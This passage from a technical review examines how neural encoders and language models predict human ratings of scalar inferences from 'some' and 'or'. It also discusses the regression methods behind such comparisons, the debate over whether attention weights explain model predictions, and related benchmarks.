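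Another choice has the opposite effect. To make the Bayesian regressions easier to fit, Schuster and colleagues left out the separate baseline that Degen had given each sentence, and also her allowance for differences in how raters respond to the features. They report that the coefficients hardly changed, but the intervals around them are too narrow. The ten or so ratings of one sentence tend to be high or low together for reasons that the features do not capture, and without sentence baselines the regression treats them as independent evidence about the partitive. If differences between sentences make up a fifth of the unexplained variance, the intervals should be wider by a factor of about √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.7. The problem is smaller in the extended regression, where the encoder's predictions account for some of these differences.

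The two errors may partly offset each other, but only redoing the analysis would show how closely. A simple remedy is to resample the 1,362 sentences with replacement, keeping each sentence's ratings together, and fit both regressions to each new sample. The spread of the decreases across samples would then account for both errors. The large decreases, such as the one for the partitive, would almost certainly remain, but the thresholds that Schuster and colleagues attach to the smaller decreases deserve less weight.

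### From "or" to "not both"

"Or" supports a scalar inference much like the one from "some". People who hear "Jane or Alex came to the party" often conclude that Jane and Alex did not both come, because a speaker who knew that both came could have said "and". Li and colleagues applied the whole sequence of methods to this inference, so their study is the closest there is to a test of whether the findings for "some" generalize.

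Li and colleagues collected ratings for 1,244 sentences with "or" from the same telephone corpus. Participants read a ten-sentence passage that ended with the target sentence, then judged how similar the target was to a version with "but not both" added after the phrase with "or". The researchers ran the study twice, once with a slider from 0 to 1 and once with the scale from 1 to 7, and collected 9 to 11 ratings per sentence each time.

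They concentrated on two features. One is the word "either", which suggests a choice between exclusive options. "You're either liberal or conservative" got a mean of 6.56 out of 7. The other is whether "or" is in a downward-entailing context, where a statement about a general category implies the same statement about a narrower one. Negation creates such a context: "I don't eat fruit" implies "I don't eat apples", but "I eat fruit" does not imply "I eat apples". Negation also reverses the relative strength of "or" and "and". "I don't believe in drugs or alcohol" rules out both, so it is a stronger statement than "I don't believe in both drugs and alcohol". Since the speaker has already made the stronger statement, a listener has nothing stronger to deny. The telephone version of the "drugs or alcohol" sentence got a mean of 1.11. A sentence with neither feature, about something that "composts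 or stores", got 3.54.

Across the sentences, "either" raised the ratings and downward-entailing contexts lowered them. But the regression explained little of the variance, even with more than a dozen predictors. Its marginal R² was 0.07, half of Degen's 0.14 for "some", and its conditional R² was 0.24, compared with her 0.46. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to sentences in which "but not both" sounds odd because the speaker was never choosing between "or" and "and". A speaker can use "or" to rephrase something, as in "12 months or 365 days", or to replace one suggestion with another. They cite an estimate that "or" has at least 20 readings.

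The encoder had the same basic design as before, but Li and colleagues also trained versions that predict the whole distribution of ratings. Participants often disagreed about a sentence, with some rating it near 1 and others near 7, and an average of 4 hides this disagreement. The best-performing version assigns a probability to each of the seven points on the scale. Li and colleagues found its success somewhat surprising because its training objective ignores the order of the points. If everyone chose 7, the objective penalizes a prediction of 1 as much as a prediction of 6.

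On held-out sentences, the mean predicted ratings correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.466 for the seven-point scale and 0.391 for the slider. *Predicting Scalar Inference and Alternativehood With Neural Sentence Encoders* (Li, 2021), a master's thesis on the same project, reports a correlation of 0.45 and describes the success as limited. The earlier encoder for "some" reached 0.78, which means it explained about 61% of the variance, compared with about 22% here for the seven-point scale.

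Part of the gap probably comes from noise in the ratings. If half of all people would rate a sentence 1 and the other half 7, single ratings have a standard deviation of 3, and the average of ten ratings has a standard deviation of 3/√10, or about 0.95. Such an average could easily come out at 3 or 5 instead of 4, and no encoder could predict which. Li and colleagues do not estimate how well the ratings could be predicted at best, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the encoder.

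### Shrinkage at low accuracy

Li and colleagues then added the encoder's predictions to their regression, and the coefficients for "either" and downward-entailing contexts shrank significantly. They conclude that the encoder captured most of the variance these features had explained.

This shrinkage is compatible with a correlation of 0.466. The correlation reflects everything that makes sentences differ in their ratings, including the twenty readings of "or" and chance differences in who rated which sentences. The shrinkage concerns only the variance that "either" and downward-entailing contexts had explained. All the predictors together had explained just 7% of the variance in individual ratings, so most of what those two had explained is still a small amount.

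Since each coefficient shrank by a × b, the encoder's predictions must have varied with the two features and must also have tracked the ratings among sentences that were alike on every coded feature. If the encoder had learned "either" and negation but its predictions were otherwise noise, both coefficients would have stayed nearly the same. The encoder therefore had some further information about these inferences, though evidently not much.

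This result is harder to assess than the one for "some" because Li and colleagues do not say whether the extended regression used only predictions for sentences outside the training data. If some predictions were for training sentences, memorized ratings could have produced part of the shrinkage.

The problem of correlates arises here too. Downward-entailing contexts in conversation often contain "don't" or "not", but these words can also appear where they don't affect "or". In "I don't know, we could meet Monday or Tuesday", for example, the listener will assume a single meeting. An encoder that lowered its prediction whenever "don't" appeared would be wrong about this sentence, but it would be right about most sentences in which "or" is under negation, so its predictions would still shrink the coefficient for downward-entailing contexts.

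### Comparing predictions on natural sentences

As a simpler check, Li and colleagues also sorted the natural sentences by whether they contained "either" and averaged the encoder's predictions for each group. They did the same for downward-entailing contexts and the rest. Like the human ratings, the predictions were higher with "either" and lower in downward-entailing contexts.

This comparison has the advantage over the regression of not involving b. An encoder that had learned only "either" would pass it, as it should. The result is also easy to interpret because it shows the direction and size of the difference on the rating scale.

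Comparing the encoder's average predictions for sentences with and without a feature could exaggerate the feature's effect, because nothing else is held constant. In Degen's data, the simple difference between partitives and other sentences was 1.5 points, but the regression estimate was 0.91. Sentences with "either" may also differ from the rest in length, topic or the kind of alternatives they mention.

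Handwritten pairs hold everything else constant, but their sentences may be unlike anything people say, and they rely on assumptions about what the right answer is. Li and colleagues contrast their approach with work by Paloma Jeretič and others, who tested models on automatically generated sentences and assumed that "or" always leads to the inference "not both". The ratings of real conversation show how often that assumption fails. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) instead judges large language models by whether they reproduce the pattern of human judgments across several inferences from "or", a pattern that helps to decide between linguistic theories.

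Editing natural sentences would change only the chosen words and keep the hesitations and subject matter of real conversation. A researcher could delete "either" from every telephone sentence that contains it, so that "You're either liberal or conservative" becomes "You're liberal or conservative", and compare the encoder's predictions before and after. The researcher could make the same comparison after changing "some of the" to "some" in the partitives that end in a noun. Some of the edited sentences would sound odd, and people would have to rate the edited versions too, because the existing ratings apply only to the originals.

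## Attention weights: what they say about the words behind a prediction

Minimal pairs and regressions both compare the encoder's predictions with its input. Attention weights come from inside the network, which computes a new set for each sentence when making a prediction. Schuster and colleagues examined whether these weights are high on the words that linguists consider relevant, such as "some" and the "of" in a partitive.

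### How the encoder computes the weights

The encoder follows the design of Lin and colleagues, in which the sentence vector is the weighted average m = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ of the LSTM's hidden states. The score behind each weight is

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ)

where training sets the numbers in W and v. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

aₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The exponentials turn modest differences in score into large differences in weight. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

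Lin and colleagues thought this design had the side benefit of showing readers which words went into the vector. They coloured each word in restaurant reviews by its weight, which they took to show how much the word's hidden state contributed.

BERT also has attention weights, but it uses them differently. Each layer of BERT contains several attention heads, and each head computes a separate set of weights for every word, which determine how much that word's vector takes from each word in the sentence. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a ten-word sentence can involve 384 × 10 × 10 = 38,400 weights. Schuster and colleagues analysed only the weights in the layer that averages the LSTM's hidden states, which has ten for a sentence of that length.

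### Three comparisons

Most of the known features are in or near the some-NP, so Schuster and colleagues expected the weights to be concentrated there if the encoder gives more weight to the words that matter for its predictions.

They first compared "some" with other words at the same position in the sentence, and "some" had a much higher average weight. Early words generally get more weight, partly because short sentences divide the total among fewer words and contribute only to the early positions. Without matching by position, "some" could therefore have a higher average weight just because it tended to come early.

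Schuster and colleagues' second comparison was between sentences with "some" in the subject and sentences with it elsewhere. English subjects usually come early, so if the weights are concentrated around the some-NP, early words should get more weight when "some" is in the subject. The word "some" could produce this difference by itself, so they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. With the earlier invented weights for "Chris ate some of the cookies" (0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15), "some" drops to 0 and the others are divided by 0.60, so "of" rises to 0.50 and "cookies" to 0.25.

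They also removed outliers and kept only sentences of up to 30 tokens. This left 1,028 sentences and happened to make the average sentence length equal in the two groups. Otherwise, the group with shorter sentences would have had higher weights simply because of their length, since the average weight is 0.10 in a ten-token sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-token one.

With these controls, early words still had more weight when "some" was in the subject. This shows that the weights are higher where the some-NP is, but not that the encoder distinguishes subjects from objects. A network that gave extra weight to whatever stood next to "some" would produce the same pattern. Schuster and colleagues suggest that the hidden states in a subject may encode that it is a subject, which could partly explain the high weights, but they did not test this.

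The third comparison is between "of" in partitives and "of" elsewhere. The partitive "of" had a higher average weight. Sentence length could also explain this difference, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 128 sentences with at least two uses of "of", rescaling the weights so that all the "of"s in a sentence added up to 1. If a partitive "of" has a weight of 0.12 and another "of" in the same sentence has 0.04, they become 0.75 and 0.25. This removes the effect of length and of how much weight the rest of the sentence receives. The partitive "of" still had a higher weight, and they conclude that the model learned an association between the partitive and inference strength.

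The weights don't support so strong a conclusion. A partitive "of" always comes directly after "some", and the second comparison already showed that words near "some" get more weight. It would help to compare "of" in "some of the kids" with "kids" in "some kids", which is just as close to "some". If "kids" had an equally high weight, the result for "of" would reflect its position rather than the partitive.

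Attention weights are also always positive, so a network that wrongly lowered its prediction for partitives could give "of" the same weight as one that correctly raised it. Determining the direction of the effect requires other evidence, such as the minimal pairs.

Li and colleagues reused the encoder for "or" but do not report an attention analysis, so these patterns cannot be compared with those for a second inference.

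### What a word's vector contains

A reviewer raised a more basic objection. BERT's vector for a word contains information from the whole sentence, and by the last layers it may contain very little about the word itself. If so, a high weight at "of" would not show that "of" mattered.

Schuster and colleagues responded by repeating the analysis with an encoder that uses GloVe's fixed word vectors. They found the same qualitative patterns. They still advise researchers to rely on attention weights only alongside other analyses.

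The GloVe result shows that the patterns can arise without BERT's mixing. It is much weaker evidence about the BERT encoder itself, because the GloVe encoder is a separate network with its own LSTM and attention component, and it predicts the ratings less accurately. Two networks can also have similar average weights even if the vectors they average contain different information.

The second reason is that the attention component averages the LSTM's hidden states, which already mix in the words on both sides, rather than the GloVe vectors themselves. The GloVe encoder therefore removes one source of mixing but leaves the mixing done by the LSTM.

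Every sentence in the dataset contains "some", and GloVe gives it the same vector each time, so the word alone cannot help the network distinguish a sentence rated 2 from one rated 6. The hidden state for "some" can help only through what the LSTM has added from the surrounding words, such as the fact that "of" comes next. The high weight on "some" is therefore poor evidence that the word itself matters, but it suggests that the network collects information about the sentence at that point. Similarly, a low weight on "of" would not have shown that the partitive was unimportant, since the information could have reached the average through the hidden state for "some".

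A cleaner control would apply attention directly to the GloVe vectors, without an LSTM. This network might predict badly because it would have no information about which words were adjacent, but each attention weight would correspond to a single word.

### Why weight is not influence

Even if each hidden state contained information about only its own word, the attention weights would not measure how much each word affects the prediction, because a word's effect also depends on the hidden state being weighted.

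The number z that the final layer passes through the sigmoid is w · m + b, where w is a learned vector and b a constant. Since m is a weighted average, z can be divided exactly among the words:

z = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ + b, where cₜ = w · hₜ

Here cₜ is the contribution that word t's hidden state would make if it had all the weight. An invented example with two words shows the difference:

| Word | Weight | Contribution at full weight | Amount added to z |
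|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The second word has a quarter of the first word's weight but adds five times as much to z, so a reader who looked only at the weights would be wrong about which word affects the prediction more. If b is zero, z is 0.48 and the predicted rating is about 4.7. The rating would be about 4.1 without the second word's 0.40 and about 4.6 without the first word's 0.08.

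Schuster and colleagues report only the weights, but anyone with the trained encoder can also calculate cₜ, including its sign. The average of aₜcₜ at partitive "of" would show whether the hidden state there raises or lowers the prediction, and by how much.

### Tests of attention as an explanation

Several groups tested whether this gap between weight and influence matters in practice, using networks much like this one.

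In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews, recognizing diagnoses in medical records and answering questions. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

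For the first test, they used two other measures: how much the output changed when they deleted the word, and the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM, average agreement between the weights and the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. In networks that had no LSTM and processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. For the film reviews, the figures were 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 without it. This difference matters for the GloVe control because it suggests that an LSTM's mixing is enough to weaken the link between weights and words.

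For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and left the hidden states unchanged. This often barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, and they often succeeded. For this review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead. Changing the weights did change the output for medical records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words decide the diagnosis in these records.

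They acknowledge that gradients are not a perfect standard either, and that τ may be low because the measures rank many unimportant words differently. But such differences should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally much higher.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention weights reflect the importance of the hidden states, whatever information those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the network assigned the text to a different class.

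Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. However, in networks that attend to the sentences of a document, neither removal changed the classification in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of importance until the classification changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared the ranking by weight with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did.

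In the inference encoder, the gradient of z with respect to aₜ is cₜ. The result therefore matches the arithmetic above. Ranking items by contribution tends to find the influential ones sooner than ranking them by weight.

Their method also shows that influence depends on the definition of removal. Removing a hidden state and rescaling the other weights changes the weighted sum s = a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ by

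aₜ(s − cₜ) / (1 − aₜ)

In the two-word example, removing the first word gives all the weight to the second, and the sum rises from 0.48 to 2.0. Removing the second word lowers it to 0.10. By this measure the word with the higher weight has more influence, the opposite of the earlier result. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures what a word adds to the sum, while the second measures how the sum would change if the word were absent. Serrano and Smith preferred the second because leaving the weights unscaled would shrink the sum to a size that never occurred in training.

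Serrano and Smith also found that classifications changed after far fewer removals when the network had no LSTM-like component, and that the weights were then about as good a guide as the gradients. They conclude that recurrent encoders spread information from a few words across many hidden states. They mention earlier work on machine translation in which this shifted the attention by one word. That would be enough to confuse "some" with "of".

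**In defence of attention.** Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, ignoring the component that normally computes them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which can be combined in many ways to give the same single output. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes how the network reached its output, from a plausible one, which makes sense to people but may not describe the actual process.

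They set themselves a harder task than Jain and Wallace had, training a complete second network to match the first one's outputs while using different weights. On film reviews, the second network classified as well as the original, and the outputs differed by 0.014 on average. The weights differed by 0.405 on a measure with a maximum of about 0.69. So a network that computes its own weights can also reach nearly the same outputs with quite different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

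Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the original weights contained useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using a fixed set of weights. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews | Single sentences from film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
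| All words equal | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Second network, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights worked best in all three cases, although the second network's weights did equally well on a fourth dataset, about anemia. This suggests that the original weights are not arbitrary, but it does not quite show that they measure the importance of individual words. The LSTM network had processed the whole text before computing them, so they can pass on information about context. For example, the LSTM could give "good" less weight whenever "not" came before it, and the simple network would benefit without processing the two words together.

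Their simplest test, which is also the most useful one for the inference encoder, was to make all the attention weights in the LSTM network equal and retrain it. On two news datasets the F1 score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that attention weights cannot explain a network's predictions if the network performs about as well without learning them. The score fell more on diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

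Schuster and colleagues found that attention improved their encoder over using the LSTM's final hidden state, but they did not compare it with an equal average of all the states. The learned weights may therefore contribute little to the correlation of 0.78. If an encoder with equal weights did about as well, the attention patterns for "some" and "of" would describe a component that barely improves the predictions.

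Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little for single sentences from film reviews but a good deal for records of patients without diabetes. Schuster and colleagues could run a similar check with the six networks they trained for cross-validation.

### Hidden states that are too alike

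Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, suggest why shuffling the weights often has so little effect. An LSTM updates one running summary as it moves through a sentence, so the hidden states at different words are similar. If they were all identical, any set of weights would produce the same average. In the formula for removal, every cₜ would then equal s, so the change would always be zero.

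They measured the similarity as conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text:

conicity = (1/n) × Σ cos(hₜ, h̄)

A value of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. The average across the datasets was between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. The weights also often made little sense to a human reader. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention.

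Mohankumar and colleagues then added a penalty for high conicity to the training objective. Conicity dropped to between 0.04 and 0.24, mostly with little change in accuracy, and shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs considerably. Punctuation received only 3.1% of the attention on Yelp reviews, and the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79. So attention over LSTM states can be informative, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

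The inference encoder averages LSTM states and was trained without such a penalty, so the problem may well affect it. Schuster and colleagues do not report how similar its states are. A comparison with random vectors would have to allow for short sentences, because n random directions have a conicity of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten words.

However, high conicity would not be decisive. Values of 0.77 and 0.43 correspond to angles of about 40 and 65 degrees from the mean, so there could still be real differences between states. The final layer also responds to only one direction, w, so the spread of the cₜ values within each sentence would be a better measure than conicity. If these values were nearly equal, the weights on "some" and "of" would have almost no effect on the predicted rating, even if the averages showed a clear pattern. The encoder could still depend on the partitive even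 then, because all the hidden states would contain information about it.

### Attention weights in current language models

Large language models have hundreds of attention heads and usually no single layer that averages a sentence. A common shortcut is to average the weights of all the heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to rely on each head. Their score for a piece of text is

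score = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θₖAₖ

where Aᵢ is the attention that head i gives the text while the model writes its answer, and θᵢ is a learned coefficient.

To find the coefficients, they randomly removed each part of the input with a probability of one half and recorded how probable the model's original answer still was. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these effects. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new text requires no removals.

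The scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every new text. A plain average over heads was much less accurate, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

Attention weights can therefore reliably indicate influence once a researcher has used removals to identify which heads to trust. This method doesn't help with the inference encoder, because its averaging layer has only one set of weights, and multiplying them all by the same positive coefficient would not change their order.

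The encoder is small enough not to need a shortcut. Removing each token of a 30-token sentence in turn takes only 30 runs. But deleting "of" from "Chris ate some of the cookies" leaves "Chris ate some the cookies", and the prediction might change because that is ungrammatical. Deleting "of the" instead leaves the grammatical "Chris ate some cookies", which forms a minimal pair with the original.

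In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions, in every layer and head of four language models. They then tested whether the models made better use of earlier context.

With the largest constant, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Performance did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and worsened in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though that last result comes from only two runs. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly canceled out.

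However, Dangal and Shakya found that replacing prepositions with line breaks worsened OPT-1.3B's predictions more than replacing the same number of content words did, at 16 of the 21 distances they tested. They conclude that function words contribute through what the model computes at their positions rather than through how much attention they receive.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, where the average weight in OPT-1.3B rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a small change in absolute terms. They also applied the same constant to every head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that heads differ greatly in how well their weights reflect influence, so the constant may have helped in some heads and hurt in others. The result is stronger evidence against average attention as a measure of importance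 than against attention as a mechanism.

"Of" is also a function word, and the equivalent experiment would be easier to interpret on the inference encoder, which has only one set of attention weights. A researcher could double the weight on each partitive "of", rescale the others, and see whether the predicted rating rises. A rise would show that the hidden state at "of" pushes the prediction towards "not all", but not which information in that state is responsible, since the LSTM and BERT have both mixed in information from "some", the noun and the rest of the sentence.

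## Language models never trained on the ratings

Schuster and colleagues trained their encoder on hundreds of human ratings, which may have taught it that "some of" goes with a strong inference. The encoder used word vectors from BERT, and it is hard to tell how much of the association BERT had already learned from ordinary text. A language model never trained on the ratings avoids this problem. If its probabilities rise and fall with people's ratings, it must have learned something related to the inference from text alone.

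A language model outputs word probabilities, not the strength of an inference, so researchers have to choose a word, or an answer to a question, whose probability can stand in for the rating. The results depend heavily on that choice.

### The probability of "all"

A speaker's choice of "some" is informative about "all" only if the speaker might well have said "all". In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, working with Degen and Schuster, turned this into a testable prediction that the inference from "some" to "not all" is stronger the more a listener expects "all" as the alternative in a particular sentence.

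They used BERT to estimate those expectations. They took Degen's 1,363 sentences, inserted "but not all" after "some", as she had done for her raters, and hid the word "all". For the country music sentence, BERT's input was "I like some, but not ___, country music", and its output was a probability for every word that could fill the gap. The surprisal of "all" is

surprisal = −log P(all)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a surprisal of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. If the prediction is right, sentences with lower surprisal should have higher ratings.

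Linguists disagree about whether listeners compare the speaker's sentence with other wordings or with other ideas. A listener might have a larger quantity in mind without thinking of the word "all" specifically. Hu and her co-authors therefore calculated a second, concept-based surprisal from eight words that can contrast with "some": "each", "every", "few", "half", "much", "many", "most" and "all". The formula is

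concept-based surprisal = −log [ Σ P(a) × sim(a, all) / Σ sim(a, all) ]

where both sums run over the eight words, and sim(a, all) is the cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors for word a and "all".

In an invented example with three of the words, the similarity to "all" is 1 for "all" itself, 0.8 for "most" and 0.6 for "few". In one sentence, BERT gives "all" a probability of 0.2, "most" 0.6 and "few" 0. The weighted average is (0.2 + 0.48) / 2.4 ≈ 0.28, which gives a surprisal of 1.26. In another sentence, "all" still has a probability of 0.2 but the other two have 0, so the average is 0.08 and the surprisal is 2.48. The ordinary, string-based surprisal of "all" is 1.61 in both sentences.

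String-based surprisal correlated with the human ratings at −0.400 and concept-based surprisal at −0.432, so they account for 16% and 19% of the variance. The raw probability of "all" correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.482, and accounts for 23%. "All" is very likely in most of the sentences, so the surprisals cluster near zero, and a straight line fits them poorly.

These figures are well below the 44% that Degen's hand-coded features explain and the 61% that the trained encoder explains. But they come from a single number per sentence, and nobody adjusted BERT to predict ratings. BERT evidently learned something from text alone that is related to the strength of the inference.

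It is less certain that this something is an expectation about alternatives. BERT filled the gap in the same edited sentence that Degen's raters had judged. Without a partitive, the edited phrase is stilted ("some, but not all, cookies"), which may have lowered the ratings, as discussed earlier, and would also raise BERT's surprisal. A test could check this by moving the gap into a separate clause, as in "Chris ate some cookies, but Chris did not eat ___ of them". The words next to the gap would then be the same with or without a partitive in the first clause.

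The list of eight words causes a smaller problem. "Some, but not much, planning" is a natural phrase, so BERT might give "much" a high probability in the planning sentence, where raters found almost no "not all" inference. This would lower the concept-based surprisal and wrongly predict a strong inference, unless the GloVe similarity between "much" and "all" is low.

### What surprisal adds to the known features

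Hu and her co-authors also included both surprisals in a regression with Degen's features. The table lists the coefficients beside those from Degen's original regression.

| Predictor | Degen's regression | With both surprisals added |
|---|---|---|
| Partitive | 0.91 | 0.658 |
| Determiner strength | −0.50 | −0.470 |
| Subject position | 0.41 | 0.495 |
| Previous mention | 0.31 | 0.287 |
| No modifier | 0.12 | 0.157 |
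| Sentence length | 0.15 | 0.189 |
| String-based surprisal | – | 0.008 |
| Concept-based surprisal | – | −0.782 |

In a regression containing both measures, concept-based surprisal significantly predicted the ratings and string-based surprisal did not (coefficient 0.008, p = 0.96). The two measures overlap, so this result means only that string-based surprisal adds nothing once concept-based surprisal is included. On its own, string-based surprisal predicts the ratings almost as well as concept-based surprisal does.

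All of Degen's features remained significant. Only the partitive's coefficient was much smaller than in her regression, by about 0.25. According to the shrinkage formula, concept-based surprisal, with its coefficient of −0.782, would have to be about 0.32 lower for partitives than for other sentences to produce that drop. This estimate is rough because the two regressions may differ in other respects. The other coefficients hardly changed or grew slightly, whereas the trained encoder's predictions accounted for most of the effects of both the partitive and subject position.

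Despite this contrast, BERT may still have learned about subjects and partitives from text. It represents each word with hundreds of numbers, and the surprisal of one missing word reflects only part of that information. The encoder's upper layers could use any of the information that helped predict the ratings. The encoder may therefore have learned the associations from the ratings, or learned from them only which of BERT's existing information to use.

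A researcher could use the minimal pairs from the earlier experiment to test, without any ratings, whether BERT's expectations depend on the partitive. This would mean inserting "but not ___" into all 800 sentences and checking whether "all" becomes more probable when "of the" is present. For "some", *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives* reports results only on natural sentences.

The same paper tested 148 other pairs of words, such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", using GPT-2 and human answers from four earlier experiments. People's answers varied widely between pairs. In one experiment, 4% concluded "not hideous" from "ugly", while 100% concluded "not always" from "sometimes". String-based surprisal predicted these differences in one of the four datasets (−0.361), and concept-based surprisal predicted them in three (−0.342 to −0.415). Concept-based surprisal failed only in the smallest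 dataset, which had 28 participants and 39 pairs. For "big", GPT-2 assigned a high probability to "huge", but the experimenters had asked people about "enormous", so only the concept-based measure took that probability into account.

### Benchmarks with one label for every "some"

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied a simpler question, whether a model infers "not all" from "some" at all. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, they tested models trained on MultiNLI, a large dataset for general inference. Each MultiNLI item is a pair of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

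Each sentence pair in their own test set, IMPPRES, has two labels. When the first sentence is "Jo ate some of the cake" and the second is "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", the logical label is neutral, because Jo may have eaten all of it, and the pragmatic label is entailment. They generated 100 sets of sentences for "some" and "all", with six such pairs in each set, along with control pairs that test whether the model understands negation. BERT passed the controls, but two simpler models did not.

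BERT's answers matched the pragmatic labels in 55% of cases, the logical labels in 36% and neither in 9%. The paper's abstract says that BERT reliably treats these inferences as entailments, and *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) later summarized the result as "nearly always". Both descriptions are stronger than the 55% figure supports. BERT gave the pragmatic answer more often when "some" was in the first sentence of the pair, and less often when the pair contained a negation. For pairs such as "or" and "and", its answers suggested that it treated the two words as synonyms.

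BERT probably did not learn the inference from MultiNLI. Three experts examined 200 MultiNLI pairs, and at least two of them agreed that there was an implicature in only three pairs. None of those three involved a scale such as "some" and "all". Jeretič and colleagues suggest that the knowledge came from pretraining, since people write ordinary text assuming that readers will draw such inferences. Their result supports the idea that text can teach a model to associate "some" with "not all".

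IMPPRES cannot show whether a model trained on text also learns when that inference is strong, because it applies the same pair of labels to every sentence with "some" in a given relation. Under the pragmatic labels, a model that answered "entailment" for both the country music sentence (rated 6.9 out of 7) and the planning sentence (1.4) would score 100%. A model that followed the human ratings would answer "entailment" only for country music and score 50%.

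Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three sizes each of two language model families, Flan-T5 and Qwen2. The study covers 60 scales, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each. In the direct method, Cho compared the probabilities the model gave to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". In the prompted method, Cho asked the model which conclusion follows.

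The two methods barely agreed, with correlations ranging from −0.15 to 0.27 across models and prompts. When a prompt asked Qwen2 to choose between the two conclusions, it often gave the supposedly correct answer close to 100% of the time. But in eight of nine conditions, its accuracy was essentially the same for every scale, including those on which people seldom draw the inference.

Cho measured this variation as the slope of a line through the accuracies for the 60 scales, arranged by how readily they trigger the inference. None of the 48 reported slopes is positive. This would be surprising if the order came from human judgments, since at least a few models should have got it partly wrong, but expected if Cho had sorted each model's scales by that model's own accuracy. The slopes are therefore better evidence of how much a model's answers vary than of whether they vary as people's do.

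The direct method has a different weakness. "The movie is not excellent" is one word longer than the sentence it is compared with, and a model may assign it a lower probability whatever comes before it. This could explain why Qwen2 scored so low on the direct test. Subtracting the log probability each sentence has when "The movie is good" does not precede it would remove much of this bias.

### Correct answers without the utterance

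*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline for prompted answers. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, has 46 "some" sentences from Degen's collection. In one, a speaker complains that "some places" really "nail them for tax". The prompt gives this utterance and the interpretation "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and asks whether the interpretation is true or false. The correct answer is "true" for all 46 items, so a model gets an item right if it gives "true" a higher probability than "false".

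For the control, they removed the utterance and reworded the question to ask what the model already believed. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the two large models they single out, still got every item right, as did seven of the other 26 models and settings. Llama 3.2 3B scored 48% with the utterance and 100% without it.

There are several possible reasons. The models may have learned that tax rules differ from place to place, just as Degen's raters knew that not all Kurds live in Iran. "Some, but not all" may also sound true of almost any group, since most are mixed. Or a model may be biased toward answering "true". The control does not distinguish between these explanations, but none of them depends on what the speaker said.

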